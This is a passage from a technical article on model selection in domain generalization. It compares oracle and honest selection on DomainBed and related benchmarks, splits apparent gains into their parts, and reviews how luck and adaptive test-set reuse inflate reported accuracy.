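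The programmer's suggestion was to set aside another environment for validation, which would bring the minimum to four: two for training, one for validation and one for the final test. Whether this works depends on the extra environment. If color is wrong with probability $p$ there, the color rule scores $1-p$ and the shape rule scores 75%, so validation favors shape only when

$$p > 0.25$$

Validating on an environment with $p$ = 0.15, between the two training domains, would select the color rule again. Validating on one with $p$ = 0.4 would select the shape rule, which is 75% accurate there, while the color rule is 60% accurate. Color must be less reliable than shape in the validation environment, but it doesn't have to be reversed as it is in the target. To construct such an environment on purpose, a researcher must already know which feature will fail.

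### The same methods under honest selection

VREx's developers also ran their method in DomainBed, with training-domain validation. On DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, VREx averaged 52.1% and IRM 51.8%, about the same as ERM's 52.0%, whereas both methods had previously been about 50 points ahead of ERM.

These averages are not directly comparable with the earlier 68.7%, because they cover all three choices of target and DomainBed uses a different type of network. If VREx, like ERM, scored about 73% on the two easier targets, its average implies about 10% on the reversed one.

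Fishr averages 68.8% on Colored MNIST under oracle selection and 52.0% under honest selection. The paper presents the oracle results in its main part and the honest ones in an appendix. It argues that the target should guide how strongly a model ignores features that vary between domains. The best penalty weight is small if such a feature is useful in the target and large if it is harmful, and the training data cannot show which case applies.

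The argument is correct about Colored MNIST. With the same two training domains, the color rule is the better choice if color is wrong 10% of the time in the target, and the shape rule is better if color is wrong 90% of the time. But the argument supports collecting some labeled data from the target before choosing a model, which changes the problem.

VREx's developers also compared methods in a way that is more useful to someone without labeled target data. They made harder versions of Colored MNIST in which the training domains also differ in class balance, the digits they contain or their shades of color. For each level of imbalance, they drew 340 random settings and counted how often each method beat chance on the target. At some of the levels where the training domains differed most, IRM never beat chance, while VREx did in 4.4% of trials with unbalanced classes, 23.7% with unbalanced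 digits and 2.0% with unbalanced colors.

These counts still require target labels, but nobody uses the labels to choose a model. The counts estimate the chance that a random setting from the search will work. VREx did better than IRM by this measure at those levels, but most VREx settings still failed, and oracle selection would have reported only the best VREx setting.

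## Calculating how much of a gain comes from selection

When a paper compares a new method's oracle result with an ERM result selected without target labels, the difference combines the effect of the training method with the effect of using target labels for selection. Four accuracies, one for each method under each selection rule, are enough to separate the two effects.

### Splitting an unmatched comparison

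Write $A(m, r)$ for the target accuracy of method $m$ when rule $r$ picks the candidate. The oracle gap of a method is then

$$G(m) = A(m, \text{oracle}) - A(m, \text{honest})$$

The new method's oracle result equals its honest result plus $G(\text{new})$. Subtracting ERM's honest result, and splitting $G(\text{new})$ into the amount that ERM would also have gained and the remainder, gives

$$A(\text{new}, \text{oracle}) - A(\text{ERM}, \text{honest}) = \underbrace{A(\text{new}, \text{honest}) - A(\text{ERM}, \text{honest})}_{\text{honest gain}} + \underbrace{G(\text{ERM})}_{\text{ERM's oracle gap}} + \underbrace{G(\text{new}) - G(\text{ERM})}_{\text{extra gap}}$$

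The honest gain is the improvement someone would get without target labels. ERM's oracle gap is how much ERM, the baseline, would have improved if those labels had been used for selection. The extra gap is how much more the new method improved from using them than ERM did, and it is negative if ERM improved more.

When both methods use oracle selection in a matched comparison, the new method's lead is the sum of the honest gain and the extra gap. A reader who doubts a published comparison can estimate this lead by rerunning only ERM, with oracle selection and the same search effort, and subtracting ERM's oracle gap from the published difference. To separate the honest gain from the extra gap, the reader also needs an honest result for the new method.

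### The DomainBed results

The 2021 conference version of the DomainBed paper gives all four accuracies for each of the 13 methods that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared with ERM. (The 2020 version has slightly different numbers, such as 52.0% instead of 51.5% for ERM on Colored MNIST.) The table shows the result from training-domain validation, followed by the oracle result, for ERM and three other methods. CORAL has the highest average under both rules. It matches the means and covariances of the network's internal features across the training domains.

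| Dataset | ERM | IRM | VREx | CORAL | ERM's oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 → 57.8 | 52.0 → 67.7 | 51.8 → 67.0 | 51.5 → 58.6 | 6.3 ± 0.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 → 97.8 | 97.7 → 97.5 | 97.9 → 97.9 | 98.0 → 98.0 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| VLCS | 77.5 → 77.6 | 78.5 → 76.9 | 78.3 → 78.1 | 78.8 → 77.7 | 0.1 ± 0.5 |
| PACS | 85.5 → 86.7 | 83.5 → 84.5 | 84.9 → 87.2 | 86.2 → 87.1 | 1.2 ± 0.4 |
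| Office-Home | 66.5 → 66.4 | 64.3 → 63.0 | 66.4 → 65.7 | 68.7 → 68.4 | −0.1 ± 0.6 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 → 53.0 | 47.6 → 50.5 | 46.4 → 51.4 | 47.6 → 52.8 | 6.9 ± 1.8 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 → 41.3 | 33.9 → 28.0 | 33.6 → 30.1 | 41.5 → 41.8 | 0.4 ± 0.1 |
| Average | 66.6 → 68.7 | 65.4 → 66.9 | 65.6 → 68.2 | 67.5 → 69.2 | 2.1 ± 0.3 |

On Colored MNIST, an unmatched comparison puts IRM's 67.7% against ERM's 51.5%, a difference of 16.2 points. The split is

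$$16.2 = 0.5 + 6.3 + 9.4$$

IRM's apparent gain is 16.2 points, of which only 0.5 points would remain without selection on target labels. Selecting on the same labels would have raised ERM's accuracy by 6.3 points, and it raised IRM's by 9.4 points more than that. Selection therefore accounts for 97% of IRM's apparent gain. For VREx, the apparent gain is 15.5 points, the corresponding parts are 0.3, 6.3 and 8.9 points, and selection accounts for 98%.

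Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give a standard error for every accuracy. If the errors are independent, the standard error of a sum or difference is the square root of the sum of their squares. IRM's extra gap depends on all four accuracies, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 1.2^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 1.2$$

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from IRM's oracle result. The calculation is approximate because the two rules share their training runs. A researcher with the original logs can avoid this problem by computing each term separately for each of the three repetitions and taking the standard error of the three values.

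### The reversed target alone

The Colored MNIST results above are averages over the reversed target and two easier targets, where the selection rule makes almost no difference. IRM goes from 72.5% to 72.0% on one easier target and from 73.3% to 72.5% on the other, while ERM changes by at most 0.1 points. The effect of selection on the average is therefore only about a third of its effect on the reversed target.

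| Method and target | Unmatched difference | Honest gain | ERM's oracle gap | Extra gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, average of three | 16.2 ± 1.2 | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 6.3 ± 0.2 | 9.4 ± 1.2 |
| VREx, average of three | 15.5 ± 1.3 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 6.3 ± 0.2 | 8.9 ± 1.3 |
| IRM, reversed | 48.5 ± 3.3 | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 18.7 ± 0.5 | 29.6 ± 3.4 |
| VREx, reversed | 45.2 ± 4.0 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 18.7 ± 0.5 | 26.3 ± 4.0 |

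On the reversed target, IRM's accuracy rises from 10.2% under honest selection to 58.5% under oracle selection, and ERM's rises from 10.0% to 28.7%. Under honest selection, IRM's gain over ERM is only 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The 67.7% average is also misleadingly close to the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported for IRM on the reversed target. The comparable DomainBed result is 58.5%.

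An average gain can be misleading even when models are selected without test-domain data. Under that kind of selection, ARM, another method in the benchmark, beats ERM by an average of 4.7 points on Colored MNIST. Most of that lead comes from the target with $p$ = 0.1, where ARM scored 82.0% and ERM 71.7%. On the reversed target, ARM scored 10.2%.

### Natural images

The oracle gap is usually much smaller on photographs and drawings. ERM gains 1.2 points on PACS and nothing on Office-Home. The exception is Terra Incognita, the set of wildlife photographs, where ERM gains 6.9 points.

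The paper's text gives ERM's average gain from oracle selection as 2.3 points, but the averages in its table, 66.6% and 68.7%, differ by 2.1. Averaging the gains on the seven individual datasets also gives 2.1. Those gains add up to 14.6 points, and Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita account for 13.2 of them, so the average doesn't describe any of the datasets well.

Even a gap of 2.1 points is large compared with the differences between methods. If researchers compared each method's oracle average with ERM's honest average of 66.6%, all 13 alternatives would appear to beat ERM. Only four beat it when every method uses honest selection, and only two when every method uses oracle selection. CORAL's oracle average is 2.6 points above ERM's honest average. This lead is the sum of CORAL's honest gain of 0.9 points, ERM's oracle gap of 2.1 points and an extra gap of −0.4 points, which is negative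 because CORAL gains less from oracle selection than ERM does. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that when all methods used the same selection rule, none improved on ERM's average by more than one point, and none of the improvements was statistically significant.

An unmatched comparison can even reverse the result. On Terra Incognita, IRM's oracle result is 4.4 points above ERM's honest one, and the split is

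$$4.4 = 1.5 + 6.9 - 4.0$$

The target labels helped ERM more than they helped IRM. When both use oracle selection, IRM trails ERM by 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 0.8. On PACS, VREx has an unmatched lead of 1.7 points over ERM, but its honest gain is −0.6, with a standard error of 0.6. Selection would then account for 135% of the lead, so reporting the terms in points is clearer than reporting them as shares.

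### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies that report both rules also find oracle gaps larger than most differences between methods. *HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2025) tested 16 methods for recognizing human activities from body-worn sensors, using six datasets and two types of network. Oracle selection raised accuracy by nearly 2 points, but the ranking of the methods stayed largely the same. With convolutional networks, ERM++, a version of ERM with a better training procedure, came first under both rules, while plain ERM rose from 11th to 8th.

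A stable ranking suggests that most extra gaps are small and that ERM shares most of the oracle gain. In an unmatched comparison on this benchmark, a typical new method would therefore gain about 2 points that ERM could have gained too. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because Lu and colleagues chose the best settings and scored them on the same target data, instead of setting aside part of it for selection, as DomainBed does.

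Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, ran more than 410,000 experiments with smartphone sensor data. They combined up to three changes to standard training: a different objective, a different network initialization and a modified architecture. For each number of changes, they took the ten best combinations under honest selection and measured their average gain over plain ERM. They then measured the gain for the same combinations again, using each run's checkpoint with the highest target accuracy.

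| Shift between domains | Changes to training | Gain with honest checkpoints | Gain with oracle checkpoints | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different dataset | One | 0.82 | 1.42 | 0.60 |
| Different dataset | Three | 2.31 | 4.31 | 2.00 |
| Different phone position | One | 1.38 | 3.35 | 1.97 |
| Different phone position | Three | 2.00 | 7.61 | 5.61 |

With three changes, honest selection gave 2.31 of the 4.31 points in the first setting and 2.00 of the 7.61 in the second. Napoli and Borin conclude that it recovers only 53% and 26% of the available gain. They do not state whether plain ERM also received its best checkpoint in the oracle comparison. If it did not, the oracle gains include ERM's own oracle gap, and the true percentages are higher.

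We can partly answer this with the formula. ERM's gap would add the same amount to every row for a given shift, so it cannot explain why the last column grows by 1.40 points in the first setting and 3.64 in the second. That growth must come from the combinations, whose training runs increasingly contain checkpoints that do well on the target but that honest selection does not pick. With one type of network, three changes averaged 1.03 points below ERM with honest checkpoints and 2.80 points above it with oracle checkpoints.

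The setup behind these gaps favored the oracle. Napoli and Borin evaluated each run every 100 steps for 10,000 steps, so the oracle could choose among about 100 checkpoints per run, whereas DomainBed allows it only one. The checkpoints the oracle chose came earlier in training on average, at about step 3,500 instead of 4,700 for one of the networks. Accuracy on the training domains often kept improving after accuracy on the target had leveled off or started to fall.

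*How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (2026) reports a larger gap for medical images. The study tested validators, which are rules for choosing a model without target labels, in unsupervised domain adaptation. The best validator's choice was on average 6.4 points less accurate than the oracle's, and up to 10.6 points less. These results pool the candidates from all the training methods, so they measure the accuracy lost by choosing without labels but cannot show whether the labels favor one method over another.

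A method's developers can also check directly whether a gain remains when models are selected without target data. *PEER pressure* (2025), which presents a method for training on a single source domain, states that its hyperparameters were tuned on the target test set. It also reports results for models selected on held-out source data and on artificially altered source images, and the method still beat the baselines in those comparisons. This is evidence that the gain does not depend on access to the target data, provided that the hyperparameters were also chosen again without it, which the paper tests in a separate experiment.

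### Winners that have learned nothing

A large oracle gap does not show that a method has learned the stable feature. On the reversed Colored MNIST target, replacing the color rule with a model that gives the same answer for every image raises accuracy from 10% to about 50%, even though the new model cannot recognize digits.

Oracle selection can even prefer the constant model to one that has learned something useful. A model that follows color on a fraction $q$ of images and shape on the rest scores $75 - 65q$ percent on this target, which is below 50% when

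$$q > \frac{25}{65} \approx 0.38$$

If a search produced a constant model and a model that used shape on 60% of images, oracle selection would choose the constant model, because it would score 50% on the test domain and the other model would score 49%.

This seems to have happened in DomainBed with MMD, a method that penalizes differences between the feature distributions of the training domains. MMD rose from 9.9% under honest selection to 50.6% under oracle selection, with a standard error of only 0.2. All three repetitions must therefore have been very close to 50%, most likely because the chosen models ignored the images. The formula still gives MMD an extra gap of 22.0 points, with a smaller standard error than IRM's.

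IRM and VREx averaged slightly above chance (50%), but neither difference is statistically significant. VREx reached 55.2% with a standard error of 4.0, which is 1.3 standard errors above chance. IRM reached 58.5%, which is 2.6 standard errors above chance. With only three repetitions, significance at the 5% level requires 4.3 standard errors.

Scores above 50% are still ambiguous, because a model can also reach them by reversing the color rule. For example, a model that follows shape on three quarters of images and color on the rest would score 58.5% on the target and about 77% on the training domains. A model that gives a constant answer on 79% of images and reverses the color rule on the rest would also score 58.5% on the target, but about 43% on the training domains. A paper that reports an oracle result on this task should therefore also give the chosen model's training-domain accuracy,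 which DomainBed already logs.

ERM's rise from 10.0% to 28.7% shows how much ordinary settings can matter. ERM has no penalty that favors shape, and its search on this dataset varied only the learning rate and batch size. Some of the resulting models relied less on color, perhaps because they had learned less or memorized more of the noisy labels, and oracle selection picked those.

Selection without target-domain data can also favor useless models. Suppose the target is the domain with $p$ = 0.1, and the training domains have $p$ = 0.2 and $p$ = 0.9. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains on one of these and tests on the other, where the relation between color and label is reversed. A model that learns color scores 10% in one direction and 20% in the other, so a model that has learned nothing is selected over it with a score of 50%. This probably explains why ERM scored only 50.0% on that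 target under leave-one-domain-out validation, compared with 71.7% under training-domain validation.

The oracle gap therefore depends on which honest rule it is measured against. On the Colored MNIST average, ERM's gap is 6.3 points against training-domain validation but 21.1 points against leave-one-domain-out validation, even though the oracle result is the same. A paper that reports a gap needs to name the honest rule used for the comparison.

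### Two readings of a large gap

If the model the oracle chooses really does use the stable feature, the gap has two possible interpretations. The gain may be unusable, since nobody could find this model without target labels. Or the training method may work, and honest selection rejects the good model because the validation data contain the same misleading correlation as the training data.

Both readings predict the same two accuracies, so the gap alone cannot show which is right. They differ on whether another selection rule, one that uses no target data, could find the good model. Researchers can test this by changing only the rule and keeping the training method and search the same. If such a rule recovers the gain, the gain is usable. A failure is weaker evidence that the gain is unusable, because another rule might succeed.

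The second reading requires that candidates with higher validation accuracy tend to have lower target accuracy. Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, examined more than 20,000 models and describe Colored MNIST as an anomaly among the DomainBed datasets because its design creates a negative correlation between validation and target accuracy. None of the other datasets has such a strong misleading feature. An explanation that fits Colored MNIST therefore may not fit Terra Incognita, where the gap is also large.

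Several researchers have proposed selection rules that use no test-domain data but consider more than validation accuracy. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) argues that validation accuracy favors ERM because ERM minimizes error on the same kind of data. It proposes instead picking the model with the lowest score on a measure of conditional dependence, calculated on held-out training-domain data.

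In *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried a related rule on the reversed Colored MNIST target. They chose the model with the lowest weighted sum of validation loss (weight 0.8) and a measure of how much the network's features differ between the training domains (weight 0.2). Accuracy improved slightly for nine of 12 methods. VREx had the largest gain, from 10.2% to 15.6%, and IRM went from 10.0% to 10.9%. Most of the weight was still on a loss that is lower for models that use color. Lyu and colleagues also considered only checkpoints between the 5th and 50th percentiles of validation loss within each run, which could have removed the models that relied least on color.

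Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, got much further by changing the validation data. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a network to predict which training domain an image came from, given the image and its label.
2. Use the features from that network to match each validation image with a similar one that has a different label.
3. Select the model with the highest accuracy on the matched pairs.

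The first step works because color disagrees with the label on 20% of images in one training domain and 10% in the other. If the domains are equally large, an image whose color disagrees with its label comes from the first domain with probability 2/3. Shape disagrees with the label on 25% of images in both domains, so it doesn't help identify the domain. The network therefore learns to represent color, and red images are matched with red ones and green with green.

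In a perfectly matched validation set, color no longer predicts the label. The color rule scores 50%, the shape rule scores 75%, and a model that follows color on a fraction $q$ of images scores $75 - 25q$ percent. Ranking such models by this score gives the same order as ranking them on the reversed target, but requires no target data. Unlike the oracle, the matched set also ranks any model that makes some use of shape above one that always predicts the same label.

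Li and colleagues followed the DomainBed protocol, so their results on the reversed target can be set beside its oracle results, in the fourth column:

| Method | Ordinary validation | Balanced validation | DomainBed oracle | Balanced training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 30.7 ± 1.1 | 28.7 ± 0.5 | 69.7 ± 1.5 |
| IRM | 10.2 ± 0.3 | 40.1 ± 5.2 | 58.5 ± 3.3 | 67.6 ± 1.5 |
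| VREx | 10.2 ± 0.0 | 49.9 ± 5.0 | 55.2 ± 4.0 | 68.3 ± 0.3 |

Balanced validation recovers all of ERM's oracle gap, 88% of VREx's and 62% of IRM's. Balanced validation can exceed the oracle result because it can select earlier checkpoints, while DomainBed's oracle uses only the last one. Much of the gap on this task therefore came from validation data that shared the misleading correlation, consistent with the second reading.

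The comparison with ERM is less favorable to IRM. Its honest gain over ERM rises from 0.2 points under ordinary validation to 9.4 (standard error 5.3) under balanced validation, compared with a lead of 29.8 under oracle selection. For VREx, the honest gain rises to 19.2 points (standard error 5.1), compared with a lead of 26.5 under oracle selection. The case that the method works but ordinary validation hides it is therefore stronger for VREx than for IRM, although the standard errors are large enough that the two gains could be similar.

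The last column shows a simpler way to get the gain, which is to match the training images in the same way. When Li and colleagues did this, plain ERM reached 69.7%, slightly above IRM and VREx with the same matching. They found a similar pattern on photographs of faces, sampled so that hats predicted whether a person had a beard and the relation reversed in the target. ERM rose from 16.8% with ordinary validation to 37.4% with balanced validation, and to 61.0% when the training data were balanced too. IRM reached 65.7% with both, but ERM's standard error was 4.9, so this lead could easily be due to chance.

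Unlike the oracle, balancing works only if color's relation to the label differs between the training domains, because it uses that difference to identify color. If color were wrong on 10% of images in both, the first step would not train the network to represent color, and the validation set would keep the misleading correlation. The missing information would then have to come from another source. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) uses a teacher who knows which features should matter. The method alters validation images until the model changes its prediction, and the teacher judges whether each change is a legitimate reason for a different label. The method then selects the model with the highest share of accepted changes, which requires knowledge of the task but no labeled target data.

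## Separating knowledge of the target from luck in the search

A candidate can win under oracle selection because it is better on the target, or because it was the luckiest of several equally good candidates on the images used to compare them. The number of candidates and test images determines how large the effect of luck can be. This effect is far too small to explain the gaps on Colored MNIST, but large enough to explain many claimed gains of about one point.

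### How much the luckiest of several equal candidates gains

Suppose that $k$ candidates all have the same true accuracy $a$, meaning the accuracy they would reach on an unlimited supply of target images. Each measured accuracy differs from $a$ by independent normal noise with standard deviation $s$, so candidate $i$ scores $V_i = a + sZ_i$, where $Z_i$ is a standard normal variable. The winner scores $a$ plus $s$ times the largest $Z_i$. All $k$ variables fall below a value $z$ with probability $\Phi(z)^k$, and the mean of that distribution gives the expected inflation:

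$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i V_i\big] - a = s\,e_k, \qquad e_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The factor $e_k$ grows slowly, from 0.56 for two candidates to 1.87 for 20, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

If 20 candidates each have a true accuracy of 67% and are scored on 10,000 test images, the standard error $s$ is 0.47 points and the highest score is too high by 0.9 points on average. With 200 test images, $s$ is 3.3 points and the highest score is too high by 6.2 points on average.

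Luck cannot explain a 15-point gap on a target of ordinary size. Since $e_k$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln k}$, an inflation of 15 points would require at least $10^{221}$ equally good candidates on a target of 10,000 images, and at least 26,000 on a target of only 200.

A gain of one point could be mostly luck. If a researcher tries 20 versions of a new method on 10,000 target images, reports the best score and runs the baseline only once, luck alone gives the new method a lead of 0.9 points. Many targets are smaller, which makes the effect larger. An average PACS domain has about 2,500 images, and at 86% accuracy the best of 20 equally good candidates would seem 1.3 points better than it is. Averaging over the four PACS domains does not help if the researcher picks a separate winner for each, because luck inflates all four scores.

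In a matched comparison, the expected inflation is the same on both sides and cancels, but some random error remains. With 10,000 images and 20 candidates per method, the measured difference between two equally good methods has a standard deviation of about 0.35 points.

This kind of luck inflates the winning score most when the candidates are equally good. If one candidate is clearly better than the rest, it wins regardless of the noise, and its score is hardly inflated. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give the example of searching 2,000 genes for the one most correlated with weight change. The selected gene's correlation tends to shrink in a replication, but it shrinks less if one gene's true correlation is much stronger than the others'.

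### Candidates that make the same mistakes

Real candidates' scores are not independent, because researchers test the candidates on the same images and the candidates tend to get the same ones wrong. An easy sample raises all their scores together, which gives none of them an advantage in selection.

Let $\eta$ be the share of images on which two equally accurate candidates are both right or both wrong. Their scores differ only because of the remaining images, so the variance of the difference is $(1-\eta)/n$. If every pair agrees to the same extent, the expected inflation becomes

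$$e_k\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\eta}{2n}}$$

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this agreement for 66 models of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The average was 85%, whereas it would have been 62% if the models had made their mistakes independently. At 85% agreement, the inflation falls from 0.9 to 0.5 points in the first case above and from 6.2 to 3.6 points in the second. The paper also found much more agreement than chance would produce among candidates from a random hyperparameter search on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

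Those test images came from the same source as the training images. On an unfamiliar domain, candidates may agree less and differ more in true accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates that repeated runs of standard training on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet differ in true accuracy by a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points, so when one seed scores higher there, the difference is mostly luck on the test images. However, the study finds real differences between runs under distribution shift.

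The model from the best seed may therefore be better on the target domain than models from other seeds. If so, it will keep its advantage on new target images, but another training run with the same settings and a new seed may not reproduce it. To check this, researchers have to repeat the training as well as the test.

### What fresh target data remove

Let $\hat{c}$ be the oracle's pick, $c_h$ the honest pick and $a(c)$ the true target accuracy of a candidate. The apparent advantage of the oracle's pick has two parts:

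$$V(\hat{c}) - a(c_h) = \underbrace{V(\hat{c}) - a(\hat{c})}_{\text{luck}} + \underbrace{a(\hat{c}) - a(c_h)}_{\text{knowledge of the target}}$$

If the researcher scores $\hat{c}$ again on target images that were not used to choose it, the new score $R(\hat{c})$ equals $a(\hat{c})$ on average, so luck in the search no longer inflates it. For 20 equally good candidates, the expected score drops back to 67%.

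Fresh target data does not remove the advantage gained from knowing the target. On the reversed Colored MNIST target, the shape model would keep its 65-point lead over the color model even on a million fresh images.

One can estimate the luck from saved records as $V(\hat{c}) - R(\hat{c})$, and the value of the knowledge as $R(\hat{c}) - R(c_h)$. DomainBed's reported scores come from images not used for selection, so luck with the selection images does not explain its large oracle gaps.

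### One bit can be enough

A choice among 20 candidates conveys at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of information about the target. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely beforehand. The choice conveys less than this maximum if some candidates were more likely to win from the start.

So few bits leave little room for luck. Russo and Zou proved that

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\text{reported score} - \text{true score}]\big| \le \sigma\sqrt{2I}$$

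where $\sigma$ measures the noise in each score and $I$ is the information that the choice carries about that noise, in natural units (one bit is 0.69 of them). With 10,000 images, one bit can inflate the score by at most about 0.6 points, and 4.3 bits by at most about 1.2. The exact calculation above gave 0.9.

There is no such limit on how much a bit of real knowledge can improve accuracy. On Colored MNIST, the bit that matters is "do not follow color", which raises true accuracy from 10% to 75%. One label from a well-chosen target image is usually enough to learn it. The color rule and the shape rule give different answers on 70% of the target images, and shape is right on 96% of those, so a researcher who looked up the label of one such image would choose the right rule 96% of the time.

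Limiting the number of queries therefore controls luck much better than it controls knowledge of the target. Russo and Zou count only information about the noise, which they call "bad". They consider the signal that would reappear in a replication good information, because ordinary data analysis is supposed to find it. But in out-of-distribution research, the method is not supposed to have the signal that reappears in every sample from the target.

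Knowledge also outlasts the search that produced it, as VREx and Fishr showed by reusing the IRM settings. Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, tested new penalties on Colored MNIST with the same inherited penalty weight, and their best method reached 74.0% on the target. (It scored only 61.7% on the training domains so, like one version of Fishr, it probably went against color on some images.)

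### Why flexible methods gain more from an oracle

Hemati and colleagues warn that methods with more hyperparameters and training tricks, such as a warm-up, can do better under oracle selection because they offer more to tune on test data. Oracle selection can benefit only from differences among the candidate models, so it helps little when every setting of a method produces about the same model.

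Suppose that the candidates' true target accuracies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, and that measurement adds independent noise with standard deviation $s$. The winner's expected lead over an average candidate then splits into

$$\text{knowledge} = e_k\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}, \qquad \text{luck} = e_k\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}$$

For 20 candidates with accuracies near 67%, the two parts are, in percentage points:

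| Spread of true accuracy, $\tau$ | Knowledge, 10,000 images | Luck, 10,000 images | Knowledge, 200 images | Luck, 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

With 10,000 images, tripling the spread from 1 to 3 points more than triples the gain from knowledge of the target, even with the same number of queries. An extra hyperparameter widens the spread if it changes what the model learns, as IRM's penalty weight does. Giving two methods the same number of draws therefore does not ensure that they benefit equally from the target.

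Hemati and colleagues report results for the same methods under three selection rules, averaged over VLCS, PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet. Hutchinson, one of their own methods, matches the loss's gradients and estimates of its curvature across the training domains. DANN trains an adversary to identify the domain from the network's features, and trains the network to prevent this. CDANN does the same within each class.

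| Method | Leave-one-domain-out | Training-domain validation | Oracle | Oracle minus training-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 67.6 | 68.0 | 0.4 |
| Hutchinson | 68.5 | 67.6 | 68.6 | 1.0 |
| DANN | 65.2 | 66.6 | 67.1 | 0.5 |
| CDANN | 64.6 | 66.1 | 67.4 | 1.3 |
| IRM | 63.9 | 65.1 | 63.1 | −2.0 |

The number of settings is evidently a poor predictor by itself of how much a method gains from the oracle, although some of the results fit the warning. Hutchinson has two penalty weights that ERM lacks, and it gains more than twice as much as ERM. But DANN and CDANN gain quite different amounts, even though Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list the same search space for both, with at least five more settings than ERM's. IRM also has extra settings but loses accuracy, probably because of the last-checkpoint rule.

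These methods differ in more than their search spaces, so the table isn't a controlled test. A better test would compare a single method's oracle gap when some settings are fixed in advance with its gap when all of them are searched, using the same number of draws in both cases.

Choosing the validation rule can also be a less obvious way of tuning on the target. In the table, Hutchinson ties with ERM under training-domain validation and leads by 1.9 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. Neither rule uses target data, but choosing between them after seeing the target results would be improper because that choice can use another bit of information about the target.

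### Using one test set again and again

The calculations so far assume that the list of candidates is fixed before anyone sees a score. In practice, researchers look at the scores, change the method and test again, which statisticians call adaptive use. For $k$ candidates fixed in advance and $n$ test examples, the largest error is of order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. If the candidates are chosen adaptively, it can reach the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. With $k = 1{,}000$ and $n = 10{,}000$, ignoring constants, these are 2.6 and 32 percentage points.

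*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack in which a contestant submits many lists of random labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and submits their majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels and 500 random lists, the vote should score about 58%, by a normal approximation, while the luckiest single list should score about 52.4%. On new data, the vote is right half the time.

Ordinary-looking analysis can have the same effect. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with 10,000 random attributes that had no relation to the label. The researchers kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training set and in a held-out set of 10,000 examples, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could have a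 true accuracy above 50%.

Their remedy, a reusable holdout called Thresholdout, stands between the researcher and the held-out data:

1. The researcher submits a model, and Thresholdout compares its accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training accuracy. The researcher learns only that the two are close.
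3. Otherwise it returns the held-out accuracy with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

If the held-out set is large enough, then with high probability every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen tolerance of the true accuracy. The number of queries can be exponential in the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of queries that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size. The proof assumes that the held-out examples are drawn independently from the distribution of interest.

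When the held-out data come from a new domain, accuracy usually drops, so most models would exceed the threshold and use up that budget even if nobody had overfitted. The theorem allows other initial estimates in place of training accuracy, but a good one would have to predict accuracy on the target, which is the original problem.

The Ladder, designed for competitions, reveals less. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best score. For $k$ submissions, the published best score is, with high probability, within an error of order

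$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

of the best true score so far. It makes no promise about the other submissions, and it too assumes independent draws from one distribution. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. Many research groups that share a benchmark and read one another's papers are in a similar position.

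Neither guarantee is tight enough to certify a one-point gain on a typical target. With 1,000 submissions and 10,000 examples, the Ladder's error bound is about 12 points, ignoring constant factors. For 1,000 queries, a tolerance of one point and a 5% risk of failure, Thresholdout needs about 99,000 examples, also ignoring constant factors, and more as its budget grows.

These are worst cases, and ordinary reuse seems to do much less damage. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions to a real competition and found no significant difference between the Ladder's ranking and the ordinary one. Mania and colleagues cite studies that built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 after years of reuse and found little or no overfitting of this kind. Mania and colleagues explain this partly by the similarity among models.

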